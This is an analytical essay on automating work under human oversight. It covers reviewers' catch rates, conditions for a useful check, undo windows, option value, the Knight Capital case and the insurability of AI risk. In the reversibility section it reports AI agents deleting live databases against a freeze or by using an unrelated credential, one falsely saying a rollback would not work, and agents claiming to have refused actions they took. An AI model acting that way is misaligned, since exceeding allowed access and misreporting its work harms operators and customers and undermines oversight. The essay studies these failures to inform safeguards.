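*c* > (*w* − *a*) / [(1 − *a*) × *w*]

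Suppose the worker is right 75% of the time and the machine 65%. The threshold is 0.10 / (0.35 × 0.75), or about 38%. In 1,000 tasks, the machine gets 650 right and 350 wrong. A worker who catches 38% of those errors finds about 133, redoes them and gets 100 right. That brings the total to 750, the same as if she had done all the tasks herself.

The threshold depends heavily on the gap in accuracy between the worker and the machine. The same worker has to catch 67% of the machine's errors if it is right half the time, but only 22% if it is right 70% of the time. For the claims office, the formula gives the same 61% threshold as the earlier cost calculation.

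Huang and colleagues also apply their formula to a clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases with and without AI. They counted a case as correct only if it matched expert labels on all 14 conditions. Using the AI saved the clinician about a third of the time per case but lowered the share of correct cases from 44.7% to 39.5%. The AI alone was correct in 36.8%. The formula implies that the clinician caught 9.3% of the AI's errors and would have needed to catch 28% to match the unaided result.

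The 9.3% estimate is fragile. The three percentages correspond to 17, 14 and 15 correct cases, so the estimate depends on the clinician and the AI together getting one more case right than the AI alone. Huang and colleagues use it to illustrate how to fit their model to data, not to test the model.

### Why a sensible worker checks too little

A worker can reason correctly about her own interests and still check less than her employer would like. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the worker gains 8 units from a success and loses 6 from a failure, so turning a failure into a success is worth 14 to her. The institution gains 14 from a success and loses 12 from a failure, so the same change is worth 26 to it. The institution also counts only 30% of the worker's effort as a loss to itself.

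Suppose doing a task by hand takes 2 units of effort. If the worker hands it to the machine and doesn't check, her success rate drops from 75% to 65%. She loses 0.10 × 14 = 1.4 units but saves 2, so she comes out 0.6 ahead. The institution loses 0.10 × 26 = 2.6 and recovers only 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 through her saved effort, so it ends up 2 units worse off.

She might still check the machine's work if she gained more from the check than the effort it took. Suppose a check takes 1 unit of effort and catches 20% of the machine's errors, which is 7% of all tasks. Redoing each of those tasks is worth 0.75 × 14 − 2 = 8.5 units to her, so she would gain about 0.6 units per check on average. That is less than the effort, so she skips it. The institution would gain about 1.3 units from the same check and give up only 0.3. She judges the machine's reliability correctly, but she bears the full effort of checking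 and has only about half as much at stake as the institution.

Her behaviour can also change abruptly. In the basic model, each extra task she delegates brings the same gain or loss as the one before, so her best choice is to delegate everything or nothing. Suppose a faster worker takes only 1.3 units of effort to do a task by hand and gets 75% of tasks right. Unchecked delegation to a machine that gets 65% right would lose her 0.10 × 14 = 1.4 units in success, so she does the work herself. If the vendor improves the machine to 66%, the loss falls to 0.09 × 14 = 1.26, slightly less than the effort she saves, and she delegates everything. The improvement to the machine therefore lowers the institution's success rate from 75% to 66%.

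Better training can have a similar effect. A worker who gets somewhat better at checking may start delegating work she used to do herself before she catches enough errors to match the results she got alone.

The change is sudden partly because the model is simple. When Huang and colleagues add a penalty that rises ever faster with the amount delegated, the change becomes gradual, although some workers still delegate too much. Real tasks also vary in difficulty and habits change slowly, which may make the change more gradual in practice. Even so, managers can't count on quality declining slowly enough for them to notice in time.

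An institution can pay workers to check if it can observe whether they do. In the example above, a bonus of 0.5 would raise the worker's return to 1.1 units and make the check worth her effort, while leaving the institution about 0.5 better off than with no check. But a catch rate of 20% is still below the 38% threshold, so the institution would do even better if she did the task by hand. A bonus for time spent on the review screen could also lead workers to scroll without checking.

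### When people and machines do better together

Two large reviews pool the results of hundreds of experiments on people working with AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

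Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the review for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the data. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). They again did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35), but this comparison used only 171 results because few experiments had tested the AI by itself. The researchers audited only 30 papers at each stage, so the agents may have made errors that nobody found. Still, the two reviews found the same pattern in almost entirely different studies, so it is unlikely to be a coincidence.

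These averages cover very different situations. In the 2024 review, combinations beat both members when the person was the better performer alone (*g* = 0.46) and fell short of the AI when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). One experiment used the same interface and the same AI accuracy for several tasks, and two of them went in opposite directions:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
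|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI got 27 of every 100 bird photographs wrong, and people must have corrected at least 17 of those errors. In every 100 hotel reviews, people changed four more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. In more than 95% of the systems they reviewed, the person had the final say, so someone who was worse at the task than the AI could still overrule it.

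Huang and colleagues' formula cannot produce the hotel result because it omits cases where a worker overrules a right answer. If their worker also rejects 10% of the machine's right answers and redoes them with her usual 75% success rate, the catch rate she needs rises from 38% to 44%. An office that counts only the errors its reviewers catch would overlook this damage.

A person who is weaker overall than the AI can still improve the result if she makes mistakes on different cases. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) model this condition mathematically in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* Suppose two readers are each right 75% of the time. If the correlation between their errors is 0.8, they disagree on only 7.5% of cases, and always choosing the right answer when they disagree would raise accuracy to just 79%. If the correlation is 0.4, they disagree on 22.5% of cases and the ceiling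 is 86%. No real method of choosing is perfect, so a team may do no better than one reader alone even when the ceiling is higher. Guo and colleagues prove that, in their model, no rule that weighs the two answers by confidence can beat the better reader once the correlation is high enough. The proof doesn't cover discussions in which the two arrive at an answer that neither had alone.

Giving a person the final decision sometimes produces better results than either the person or the AI would achieve alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people made stocking decisions after seeing recommendations from a language model that had been given a conventional planning algorithm's output. Their average score was about 10% higher than the better of two alternatives: people using the algorithm without the language model, and the language model using the algorithm without a person.

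Dividing the work may be more promising than having both parties make the same decision. The 2024 review found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task in advance, too few to settle the matter. The 2026 review found that teams with some division of labour did better, relative to their stronger member, than teams without it. This was an exploratory comparison between studies, and the studies with divided work may have differed from the rest in other ways. In a claims office, software could add up the losses while a caseworker telephones the claimant about anything the documents leave unclear. The caseworker would then add facts that the software lacked, instead of giving a second opinion on the same file.

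### Conditions for a useful check

A reviewer first needs enough time. If checking a command properly takes 30 seconds, 200 prompts take an hour and 40 minutes, and a developer with other work to finish will not spend that long. Breaks matter too, given how quickly the performance of Mackworth's observers declined and how fully it recovered after a rest.

She also needs information that doesn't come from the machine's own account of its work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent that sometimes produced defects with no visible sign of failure. People who missed defects were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the fault, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. A clearer display may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that set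 out an agent's assumptions and the task's requirements. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

A reviewer who has access to independent information may not use it. The students in Skitka's study had accurate instruments on the same screen as the automated aid and still followed its wrong instructions. To avoid this, a claims reviewer could read the original documents and write down her own figure before she sees the machine's. This takes longer, so it suits large or unusual claims better than routine ones.

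A skilled reviewer can think of the test that would expose a fault, as well as understand the answer. A programmer who knows that date calculations often fail in leap years will try 29 February, while a less experienced one may run the program once and conclude that it works. Reviewers may lose this skill if they stop doing the work themselves.

The reviewer must also be able to reject a result without being worse off for it. Some laws require human oversight, but a clerk with the authority to reject a result may still have a quota that is harder to meet if she does. In Huang and colleagues' model, the worker who catches an error also has to redo the task. An employer could credit her for that time or send the rejected case to someone else.

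Few people can give this much attention to every action, so organizations have to choose which decisions reach a person. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a proposal for measuring how far AI companies leave review to machines, includes an estimate that humans review about 50 of the 50 to 100 million AI transcripts produced each week, or 0.00005% to 0.0001%. Asking users to write rules in advance can reduce the number of prompts, but in the permission experiment with the simulated day, users who wrote such rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved actions one at a time. The high rejection rate for plans in Claude Code suggests asking users about the plan and then only about the few later actions that could do serious harm.

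An organization can test its checks by planting known errors among the real cases. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes counting the planted flaws, such as a code change with a hidden way in for attackers, that get past both AI monitors and human reviewers. To measure the human check alone, an organization would count only the flaws that reached a person. The paper also proposes measuring the time from an agent's action to the repair, since too many warnings could leave a real problem waiting in a queue.

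Planting more errors in a test gives a more precise estimate of how many a reviewer catches. If the true catch rate is 70%, the estimate is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way with 20 planted errors, and by about 9 with 100. The planted errors have to be about as hard to spot as the machine's real ones, and someone must remove them before they take effect. The same test should include correct results that look odd, to measure how often reviewers reject good work. Planting errors may also improve reviewers' performance, because observers trained with frequent signals detect more later, even when signals become rare.

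Planted errors can only represent faults that someone has thought of. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes also recording defects found later in AI-generated work, including how serious each was, how long it went unnoticed and what kind of human review it had passed. A claims office could keep the same record by reopening a random sample of approved claims each month. This would reveal errors that reviewers missed and the planted tests never included, although some of the money would already have been paid out by then.

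## Reversibility: whether an error can be undone in time

A claims office that reopens a sample of its approved claims each month will find some mistakes weeks after it has paid. How much those mistakes matter depends on what the office can still do about them. People can undo some errors by restoring the earlier state. For others they can only compensate for the harm, usually with money, and for some they can do neither.

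Most real errors are a mixture of these:

| Error | What someone can restore | What someone can compensate for | What nobody can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a file that has a backup | The file as it stood at the last backup | Later work, if someone redoes it | The time spent without the file |
| Emailing a secret to the wrong person | Nothing, once she has read it | Some of the damage it causes | She knows the secret |
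| Paying the wrong account | The money, if the bank can still get it back | Fees and interest | An eviction, if the money was for rent |
| Arresting the wrong man | His freedom, and perhaps a clean record | Lost wages and, in part, distress | The nights in a cell |
| Causing a death | Nothing | The family's lost income | The death |

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full. Whoever acted must be able to restore it without another person's help. And no outsider can have seen the changed state, received it or acted on it. A private file with a backup meets all three conditions. The email fails the last one, and deleting it from the recipient's inbox doesn't help once she has read it.

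Restoring a good backup can erase later work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file, a second writer changed a different paragraph, and a recovery program then restored the saved copy, which undid both edits. A program that compared all three versions kept the second writer's change when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but it couldn't resolve overlapping edits.

Whether an action can be reversed depends on who is trying to undo it and which institutions will help, as well as on the action itself. *CoAgent* (2026), a system for coordinating several agents, treats a payment as something no tool can take back. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that banks can void fraudulent transactions and that US law lets consumers dispute fraudulent card charges. Both can be right, because the agent has no command that reverses the payment, but the bank may.

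Compensation requires someone who can put a figure on the harm and has the money to pay for it. For some risks, that is an insurer. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026) proposes that an agent's operator post collateral in advance. The scheme would cover a deletion repairable from a snapshot, or a configuration error that runs up a capped cloud bill. It excludes public leaks and physical harm because nobody can credibly limit or measure those losses beforehand.

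### The undo window

The undo window is the time after an action during which someone can still undo it. It helps only if somebody notices the error before it closes. Suppose an undetected error is equally likely to come to light in any hour, however long it has already gone unnoticed. Noticing times then follow an exponential distribution, and the share of errors that people notice too late is

share beyond recall = e^(−*T*/*m*)

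where *T* is the length of the window and *m* is the mean time to notice. With a 24-hour window and a mean of 6 hours, the share is e^(−4), or about 2%. With the same window and a mean of 3 days, it is e^(−1/3), or about 72%.

| Mean time to notice | 24-hour window | 48-hour window | 7-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 1.8% | 0.03% | Almost none |
| 1 day | 37% | 14% | 0.1% |
| 3 days | 72% | 51% | 10% |
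| 30 days | 97% | 94% | 79% |

The share of errors beyond recall depends only on the ratio of the undo window to the average time taken to notice an error, so noticing errors twice as fast helps as much as doubling the window. An office that takes 3 days on average to notice an error could reduce that share to 5% by extending its window to 9 days, or by keeping the 24-hour window and noticing errors within 8 hours on average. If the undo itself takes 4 hours, a 24-hour window leaves 20 hours to notice the error.

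The exponential assumption is often wrong, because people tend to notice obvious errors quickly and subtle ones much later, if at all. Suppose half of an office's errors take an average of 6 hours to notice and the other half take 138 hours, so the overall mean is still 3 days. A 24-hour window then misses 43% of errors instead of 72%, but a 9-day window misses 10% instead of 5%. Nearly all the errors still hidden after nine days are subtle ones, and extending the window a little further catches few of them. An office should therefore look at the spread of its noticing times as well as the average.

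An undo window can change whether to automate. In the earlier claims example, with a reviewer who caught 15% of the machine's errors, a person was the better choice once an error cost more than about $1,355. Suppose the office can reverse any error it notices within 24 hours, at no cost, whether a person or the machine made it. If errors take 3 days to notice on average, this threshold rises only to about $1,890. If they take 6 hours on average, it rises to about $74,000, or about $63,000 if each reversal uses $200 of staff time. These figures assume the money can still be recovered, which isn't a safe assumption when a fraudster has received it.

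### What it is worth to wait

When nobody can undo a step, the remaining protection is to learn more before taking it. Economists worked out the value of waiting to learn more in the case of land, which a developer can build on later but can't easily return to wilderness. The OECD credits the idea to two 1974 papers, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

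Suppose a city is considering whether to scrap its old benefits system and move every claimant to a new one. It can't bring the old system back. In thousands of dollars, the switch gains 100 with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses 120. Acting now is worth

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = 12

This is positive, so a simple cost-benefit test would approve the switch. But suppose a pilot costing 10 would show which case holds. The city would pay for the pilot either way and switch only if the news were good:

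0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50

Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes two quantities with similar names. The first, the quasi-option value of Arrow, Fisher and Henry, is what the city gains by learning if it has already decided to wait. In this example it is 48, the expected loss the city avoids. The second is the net advantage of waiting over acting now, which is 38 after subtracting the pilot's cost.

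The advantage of waiting depends on how informative the pilot is. If the city learned nothing from it, waiting would be worth only 12 − 10 = 2. If the pilot's result were correct 80% of the time in both cases, waiting would be worth 28.4, and below about 65% accuracy the city would do better to act at once. Delaying without investigating anything has a cost but provides no information.

The advice reverses if going back is cheap. If the city kept the old system running and could return to it for 5 before the losses built up, switching immediately would be worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 5 = 58, more than waiting for the pilot. Switching immediately remains better as long as going back costs less than 25. Spending money to make a step reversible can therefore speed up automation as well as make it safer.

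### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital flooded the stock market with orders that no customer wanted. Its regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), found in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) that a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. That server still held a program Knight had stopped using in 2003. A later change had disabled the program's count of shares already traded, so it kept sending orders for trades it had already completed. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with unwanted purchases of about $3.5 billion and unwanted short sales of about $3.15 billion, and lost over $460 million on them.

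Exchanges could cancel trades made in error only if the price was far enough from a reference price. The threshold was 10% for stocks priced at $25 or less and lower for more expensive stocks. According to The Trade's *Prevention better than the cure for US equity markets*, only six of the affected stocks qualified. Knight asked the SEC for relief from more of the trades but did not get it, Lincoln Daily News (2012) reported. Cancelling a trade would have moved part of Knight's loss onto the other party, who might have placed an ordinary order.

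Knight could still sell the shares it had bought. But its own buying had pushed many prices up, and it apparently lost money by selling the shares back at lower prices (Popper, 2012, *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*). The sales therefore did not restore Knight's earlier position.

A year later, a software error at Goldman Sachs sent out options orders priced at $1 each, and about 1.5 million contracts traded within minutes. The SEC reported that the exchanges cancelled or repriced many of these trades. Two of the exchanges cancelled roughly 80% of their erroneous contracts, according to a source in Better Markets' *Goldman losses from options glitch in tens of millions* (2013). Knight's error was harder to undo because most of its trades took place at believable prices, whereas Goldman's prices were obviously wrong.

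Knight also had chances to keep the loss small. Its systems sent staff 97 e-mails about the faulty code before the market opened, but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. If the positions built up at a steady rate, they passed that limit in about a second. Staff then tried to roll back the software by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which started the old program on those servers too.

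### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from the software company Replit. During a freeze meant to prevent any changes, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The agent then told him that a rollback would not work. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data, according to his posts in LatestLY (2025). The Stack (2025) pointed out that Replit's guide had explained that a rollback would reverse database changes.

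The records were recoverable because the platform had kept earlier versions, but the time Lemkin spent dealing with the deletion was lost. The greater danger was that he might have believed the agent, stopped looking, and let the saved versions expire. Whoever runs an agent needs to know beforehand, from documentation and practice, how to restore what it destroys, because the agent's account of the damage may be wrong.

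Replit responded by separating development databases from those used by live applications. Replit's *Data recovery* now explains that rolling back the agent's work never changes the live database, which has a separate restore procedure. On one of its paid plans, Replit keeps seven days of history for these restores.

A more damaging case followed on April 24, 2026, at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. Its founder, Crane, describes it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The company was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with a login credential. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. The volume held the live database and its backups,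 and the deletion took nine seconds.

PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation e-mails. He published his account before Railway recovered the data. Railway had recovered it by April 27, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

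The company eventually got its data back, but too late for the firms to use it that Saturday. Any bookings the firms took over the weekend would also have needed merging with the recovered records, much like the second writer's paragraph in Waghmare and Sufi's tests.

Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's account. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but a program that sent the same instruction directly deleted the volume at once. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer had lost a database in the same way, and a staff member replied in Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Railway later extended the 48-hour window to deletions by programs. It also keeps off-site copies for disasters, but for more than 30 hours PocketOS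 did not know whether anyone could recover its data. Recovery that depends on a supplier's help does not meet Waghmare and Sufi's second condition, and a customer can't rely on it when planning.

### Ways to keep an error reversible

The PocketOS agent could destroy the backups because they were in the same volume as the database. Backups are safer when stored elsewhere, under credentials the agent doesn't have. The agent's credentials should also cover only its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could delete live data.

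In *CoAgent*, each tool has one part that saves what a reversal would need before the action, a second that acts and a third that restores the earlier state. Before deleting a database, for example, the tool copies the database's structure and contents, which the deletion would destroy. External mail and payments cannot be reversed this way, so *CoAgent* delays them until agents with priority have finished their work.

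A dry run shows what an action would change without changing it. Railway lets users see a list of proposed changes and discard any of them before deployment. The list gives a reviewer more to judge than a single command would, but it covers only effects the system can predict, and the reviewer still has to read it.

In a staged release, a new system handles a few cases before it handles them all. Knight copied its code to a few servers at a time from July 27, but the trading programme that used the code opened on August 1, so every server processed its first live orders on the same morning. A staged release limits harm only if the system handles real cases in the early stages and someone checks the results before the next stage.

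Delayed execution is level 6 on the ten-level scale, where the system acts unless a person objects in time. Some e-mail programs hold a message for a few seconds after the sender clicks "send", and a payment system can hold a payment for a day. The delay lets people cancel actions that they could not otherwise undo. But the formula for noticing times still applies, and few people will notice an error in a payment that nobody has yet received.

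A spending limit caps how much can go wrong before a person has to intervene, but it doesn't reverse any errors. The limit works only if a program enforces it, and none enforced Knight's $2 million limit. It needs to cover the total as well as each payment, since an agent with a $500 limit per payment can still make a thousand payments.

Some systems undo a long task by taking compensating actions. If an agent books a flight and a hotel and then can't hire a car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight, though there are cancellation fees to pay. Database engineers call this pattern a saga. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that build on such ideas: SagaLLM, which plans a compensating action for each step in advance, and STRATUS, which keeps a stack of past actions for a separate agent to reverse. *Task-State Governance* (2026) adds a screen that marks the steps a rollback can't repair,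 so that users don't assume it undoes everything.

### How well agents recover from faults

Methods for rolling back AI agents are still at an early stage. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over time, found that only 27 of 435 works provided any way to roll back, and even fewer could undo effects outside the agent. According to *Revisable by Design* (2026), a developer can always cut an agent's memory back to an earlier point but can only partly undo its changes to the world. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) found that a restored agent behaved like the original, but restoring it did not undo the effects of calls already made.

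*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents recover from a common fault. An agent tells a server to charge a customer $1,200, the server does so, and the connection fails before the confirmation arrives. The agent doesn't know whether the charge went through, and if it tries again, it may charge the customer twice.

They ran each of 2,880 trials once without the fault and once with it. The agents completed 84% of the tasks without the fault, but recovered from it in only 47% of those. Agents that simply tried again produced duplicate effects in 53% of trials. The main figures come from two small open models, which probably did worse than the best current models would. But two commercial models showed the same gap between completing a task and recovering from a fault.

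An old remedy is for the agent to attach a unique key to each instruction, so that a server that supports these keys ignores a second instruction with the same one. With such keys, agents recovered from the fault in every trial of subscription renewals and wire transfers that they could complete normally. But only three of the 12 test tasks used servers that recognized the keys, and on some of the others every retry caused a duplicate. For this fault, the server's design can matter more than the agent's skill.

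Agents' own reports can also mislead people trying to work out what to undo. *AgentAbstain* (2026) found that some agents took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. An organization therefore needs a separate record of what the agent did. It also needs to rehearse recovery. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends treating rollback as a tested procedure and identifying the effects it can't reverse before the system goes live.

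It is hard to decide which actions belong in that last group. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 agent tools into five classes, ranging from read-only to irreversible. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with an AI assistant, his ratings matched the original class for only 75 and were more severe for 67. Some disagreements were about whether an outsider might have seen the change, which a tool's description doesn't always state.

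### When waiting does the harm

Delay can also do irreversible harm, so focusing on whether an action can be undone can make waiting look safer than it is. In emergency medicine, for example, a patient can bleed to death while a doctor waits for a test result.

The option-value calculation already allows for this if it includes the harm of delay, which should be counted even though nobody has to formally approve waiting. In the city's example, the harm from waiting was 10. Had it been more than 48, acting at once would have been better, even with a 40% chance of an irreversible loss.

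Stroke treatment shows how doctors balance the harm of waiting against the value of more evidence. A clot-dissolving drug can save brain tissue if a clot caused the stroke, but can kill the patient if the cause is bleeding. Brain tissue dies while doctors wait, but they still scan the patient's head first, because a scan takes minutes and can rule out bleeding. They would not wait a day for slightly better evidence. Delaying an automated step involves the same comparison between how fast harm grows during the delay and how much anyone will learn in that time. If a benefits office held every payment for 24 hours, it would catch some errors, but it would also keep money from people who need to buy food today. The office could instead hold only payments that are unusually large or go to a new account.

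### Reversible steps that add up

Steps that are harmless one by one can cause lasting harm together. An agent changes nothing by reading a private file or opening a web page, but the address it requests can carry the file's contents to the page's owner. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded attacks on agents and compared two rules for requesting approval. A rule based only on whether each action changed anything stopped 18 of 29 attacks at the relevant step. A rule that also took into account what the agent had read earlier stopped all 29, with only nine more approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. The second rule stopped the other 11 attacks only because it treated web requests as possible leaks.

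The same problem can build up over years in an organization. Suppose an office with 40 caseworkers moves two of them to other work each month as software takes over their claims. Any single month's change is easy to reverse. But if the office later wants 40 caseworkers again and its former staff have left or lost the skill, it has to train new ones. Assume that training takes six months, each caseworker can train one newcomer at a time, and newcomers can train others once they finish.

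| Caseworkers left | Time to return to 40 |
|---|---|
| 20 | 6 months |
| 10 | 12 months |
| 5 | 18 months |
| 2 | 30 months |
| 0 | The office can't do it alone |

A manager who checks only whether each month's step is reversible will approve every step. The office could instead estimate before each step how long it would take to return to fully manual work, and stop automating when that would take longer than it could manage without the software. If it could keep claims moving for 12 months after the software failed, it would need to keep at least ten caseworkers and give them enough real claims to stay able to train others.

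## Insurability: whether someone will carry the loss

An office that can go back to manual work will still have paid some claims wrongly by then, and someone has to bear that cost. An insurer bears it in return for a regular premium. Suppose each of 1,000 firms has a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million to a software error. Each firm will probably lose nothing, but a loss could force it to close. If each pays $10,000 a year into a pool, the pool collects $10 million, enough to cover the ten losses expected in an average year. The insurer also charges for its costs, its profit and the money it must hold in case of a bad year.

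Under an insurance contract, the customer usually pays the first part of each loss, called the deductible, and the insurer pays the rest up to a limit. Insurers pass some of their risk to reinsurers, which insure insurance companies.

### Six conditions

Pooling works only for some risks. In 1982, Berliner listed eight criteria for an insurable risk, which *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) condenses to six. One of the six concerns moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care because someone else will pay. The last two columns of the table give the paper's ratings for two AI risks.

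| Condition | Why an insurer needs it | A chatbot states something false | A model that many firms share fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses happen by chance | Nobody can pool a loss that is certain | Met | Met |
| The insurer can assess how likely and how large they are | It has to set a price | Met | Partly met |
| Losses are independent | Good and bad luck average out | Met | Not met |
| The largest possible loss has a bound | The insurer has to hold enough money to pay it | Met | Not met |
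| Buyer and insurer can both accept the premium | Otherwise nobody buys or sells | Met | Not met |
| Losses don't come from intent or moral hazard | Cover would otherwise create the losses it pays for | Met | Met |

Leung and colleagues' ratings for false statements are generous. They treat pricing as feasible partly because several insurers already quote a price, but none of the AI policies they studied has a published claims record to show whether those prices are right.

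### One fault, a thousand claims

Independence matters more than the other conditions because it determines how much the pool's total loss varies from year to year. In the pool of 1,000 firms, the expected total loss is $10 million a year whether or not the firms' losses are independent. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation (the typical distance from that average) is about $3 million. If all the firms rely on one model and its failure hits them all, there is a 99% chance of no loss in a given year and a 1% chance of losing $1 billion.

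Most real pools fall between these cases. The right-hand column below assumes that each firm has a 0.9% chance of an error of its own, and that a shared fault hits every firm once in 1,000 years on average.

| | Independent losses | One shared model | Mostly independent, with a rare shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total a year | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Standard deviation | $3 million | $99 million | $31 million |
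| Money needed to pay all claims in 99.5% of years | $19 million | $1 billion | $18 million |
| Loss if the shared fault occurs | – | $1 billion | $1 billion |

An insurer that holds enough money to cover claims in 99.5% of years would hold slightly less for the mixed pool than for the independent one. It would then be $982 million short in the year the shared fault occurred. The insurer would get no warning from past claims, because the two pools look almost the same in every year without a shared fault.

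Nor would more customers help. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, give a formula for what happens as such a pool grows. If *q* is the chance of a shared fault, the variance of the average loss per firm approaches

*q*(1 − *q*) × (average loss in a year with the fault − average loss in an ordinary year)²

If a fault shared by all the insured firms has a 0.1% chance of occurring, and the average loss per firm is $1 million when it occurs and $9,000 when it doesn't, the expected loss is about $10,000 per firm. However many firms the insurer covers, the standard deviation of the average loss per firm never falls below about $31,000, three times the expected loss. If the firms' losses were independent, it would keep shrinking towards zero as the insurer covered more firms.

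Correlation also raises the premium. Suppose investors want 10% a year on the money an insurer holds against claims. Holding $19 million costs $1.9 million a year, which adds $1,900 to each firm's $10,000 premium. Holding $1 billion adds $100,000, and hardly any firm would pay $110,000 to insure against a 1% chance of losing $1 million. The insurer could limit its cover to $100,000 per firm, but each firm would then carry the other $900,000 itself.

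Insurers already handle some correlated losses, such as hurricane damage. Leung and colleagues point out that a hurricane comes from outside the insured firms and anyone can measure its strength, but neither is true of a faulty model update. An insurer can also spread its risk across Florida storms and German floods, but the same update reaches customers in both places. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments of the large models behind AI agents.

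A single customer's error can also lead to many claims. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system that passes an entire run of defective products, resulting in thousands of identical claims instead of one.

### What insurers covered and excluded in 2026

Until recently, most business insurance did not mention AI, so insurers paid for AI losses under policies whose prices did not account for that risk. The industry calls this "silent AI". Trout and colleagues put more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in this category as of March 2026.

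In January 2026 Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability insurance. This insurance covers businesses against claims that they injured someone, damaged their property or, for example, defamed them in an advertisement. The broadest form, CG 40 47, removes all of that cover for harm "arising out of" generative AI. CG 40 48 removes only the cover for defamation and similar harms, and CG 35 08 applies to finished products and completed work. The definition of generative AI, printed in Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, includes any trained model "with the ability to create content or responses".

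It is unclear how broadly "arising out of" applies. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, says the exclusion could apply even if a contractor used AI for only one cost estimate, provided that estimate contributed to a later claim. The law firm Jones Day, which writes for policyholders, counters in *"A-Eye" on Coverage* that established legal principles require exclusions to be clearly worded and read narrowly. No leading court case had settled the question by July 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

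Insurers quickly sought permission to use the exclusions. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators to let them exclude AI damage from general liability policies, and the regulators approved more than 80% of the requests, according to a report by The Information cited in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that AIG and W. R. Berkley had also filed by April, and that by July 31 the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage had found 4,078 state filing records for AI exclusions, 2,369 of them in force. A filing allows an insurer to add an exclusion, so these counts don't show how many customers have one.

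For much office work, the ISO forms matter less than Berkley's "absolute" AI exclusion for errors and omissions insurance, the type that covers professional mistakes. A claims office that pays someone too little would rely on that insurance, because the harm is financial and general liability insurance is mainly for injury and damage. The exclusion's definition of AI covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions, which, read literally, includes an ordinary spam filter.

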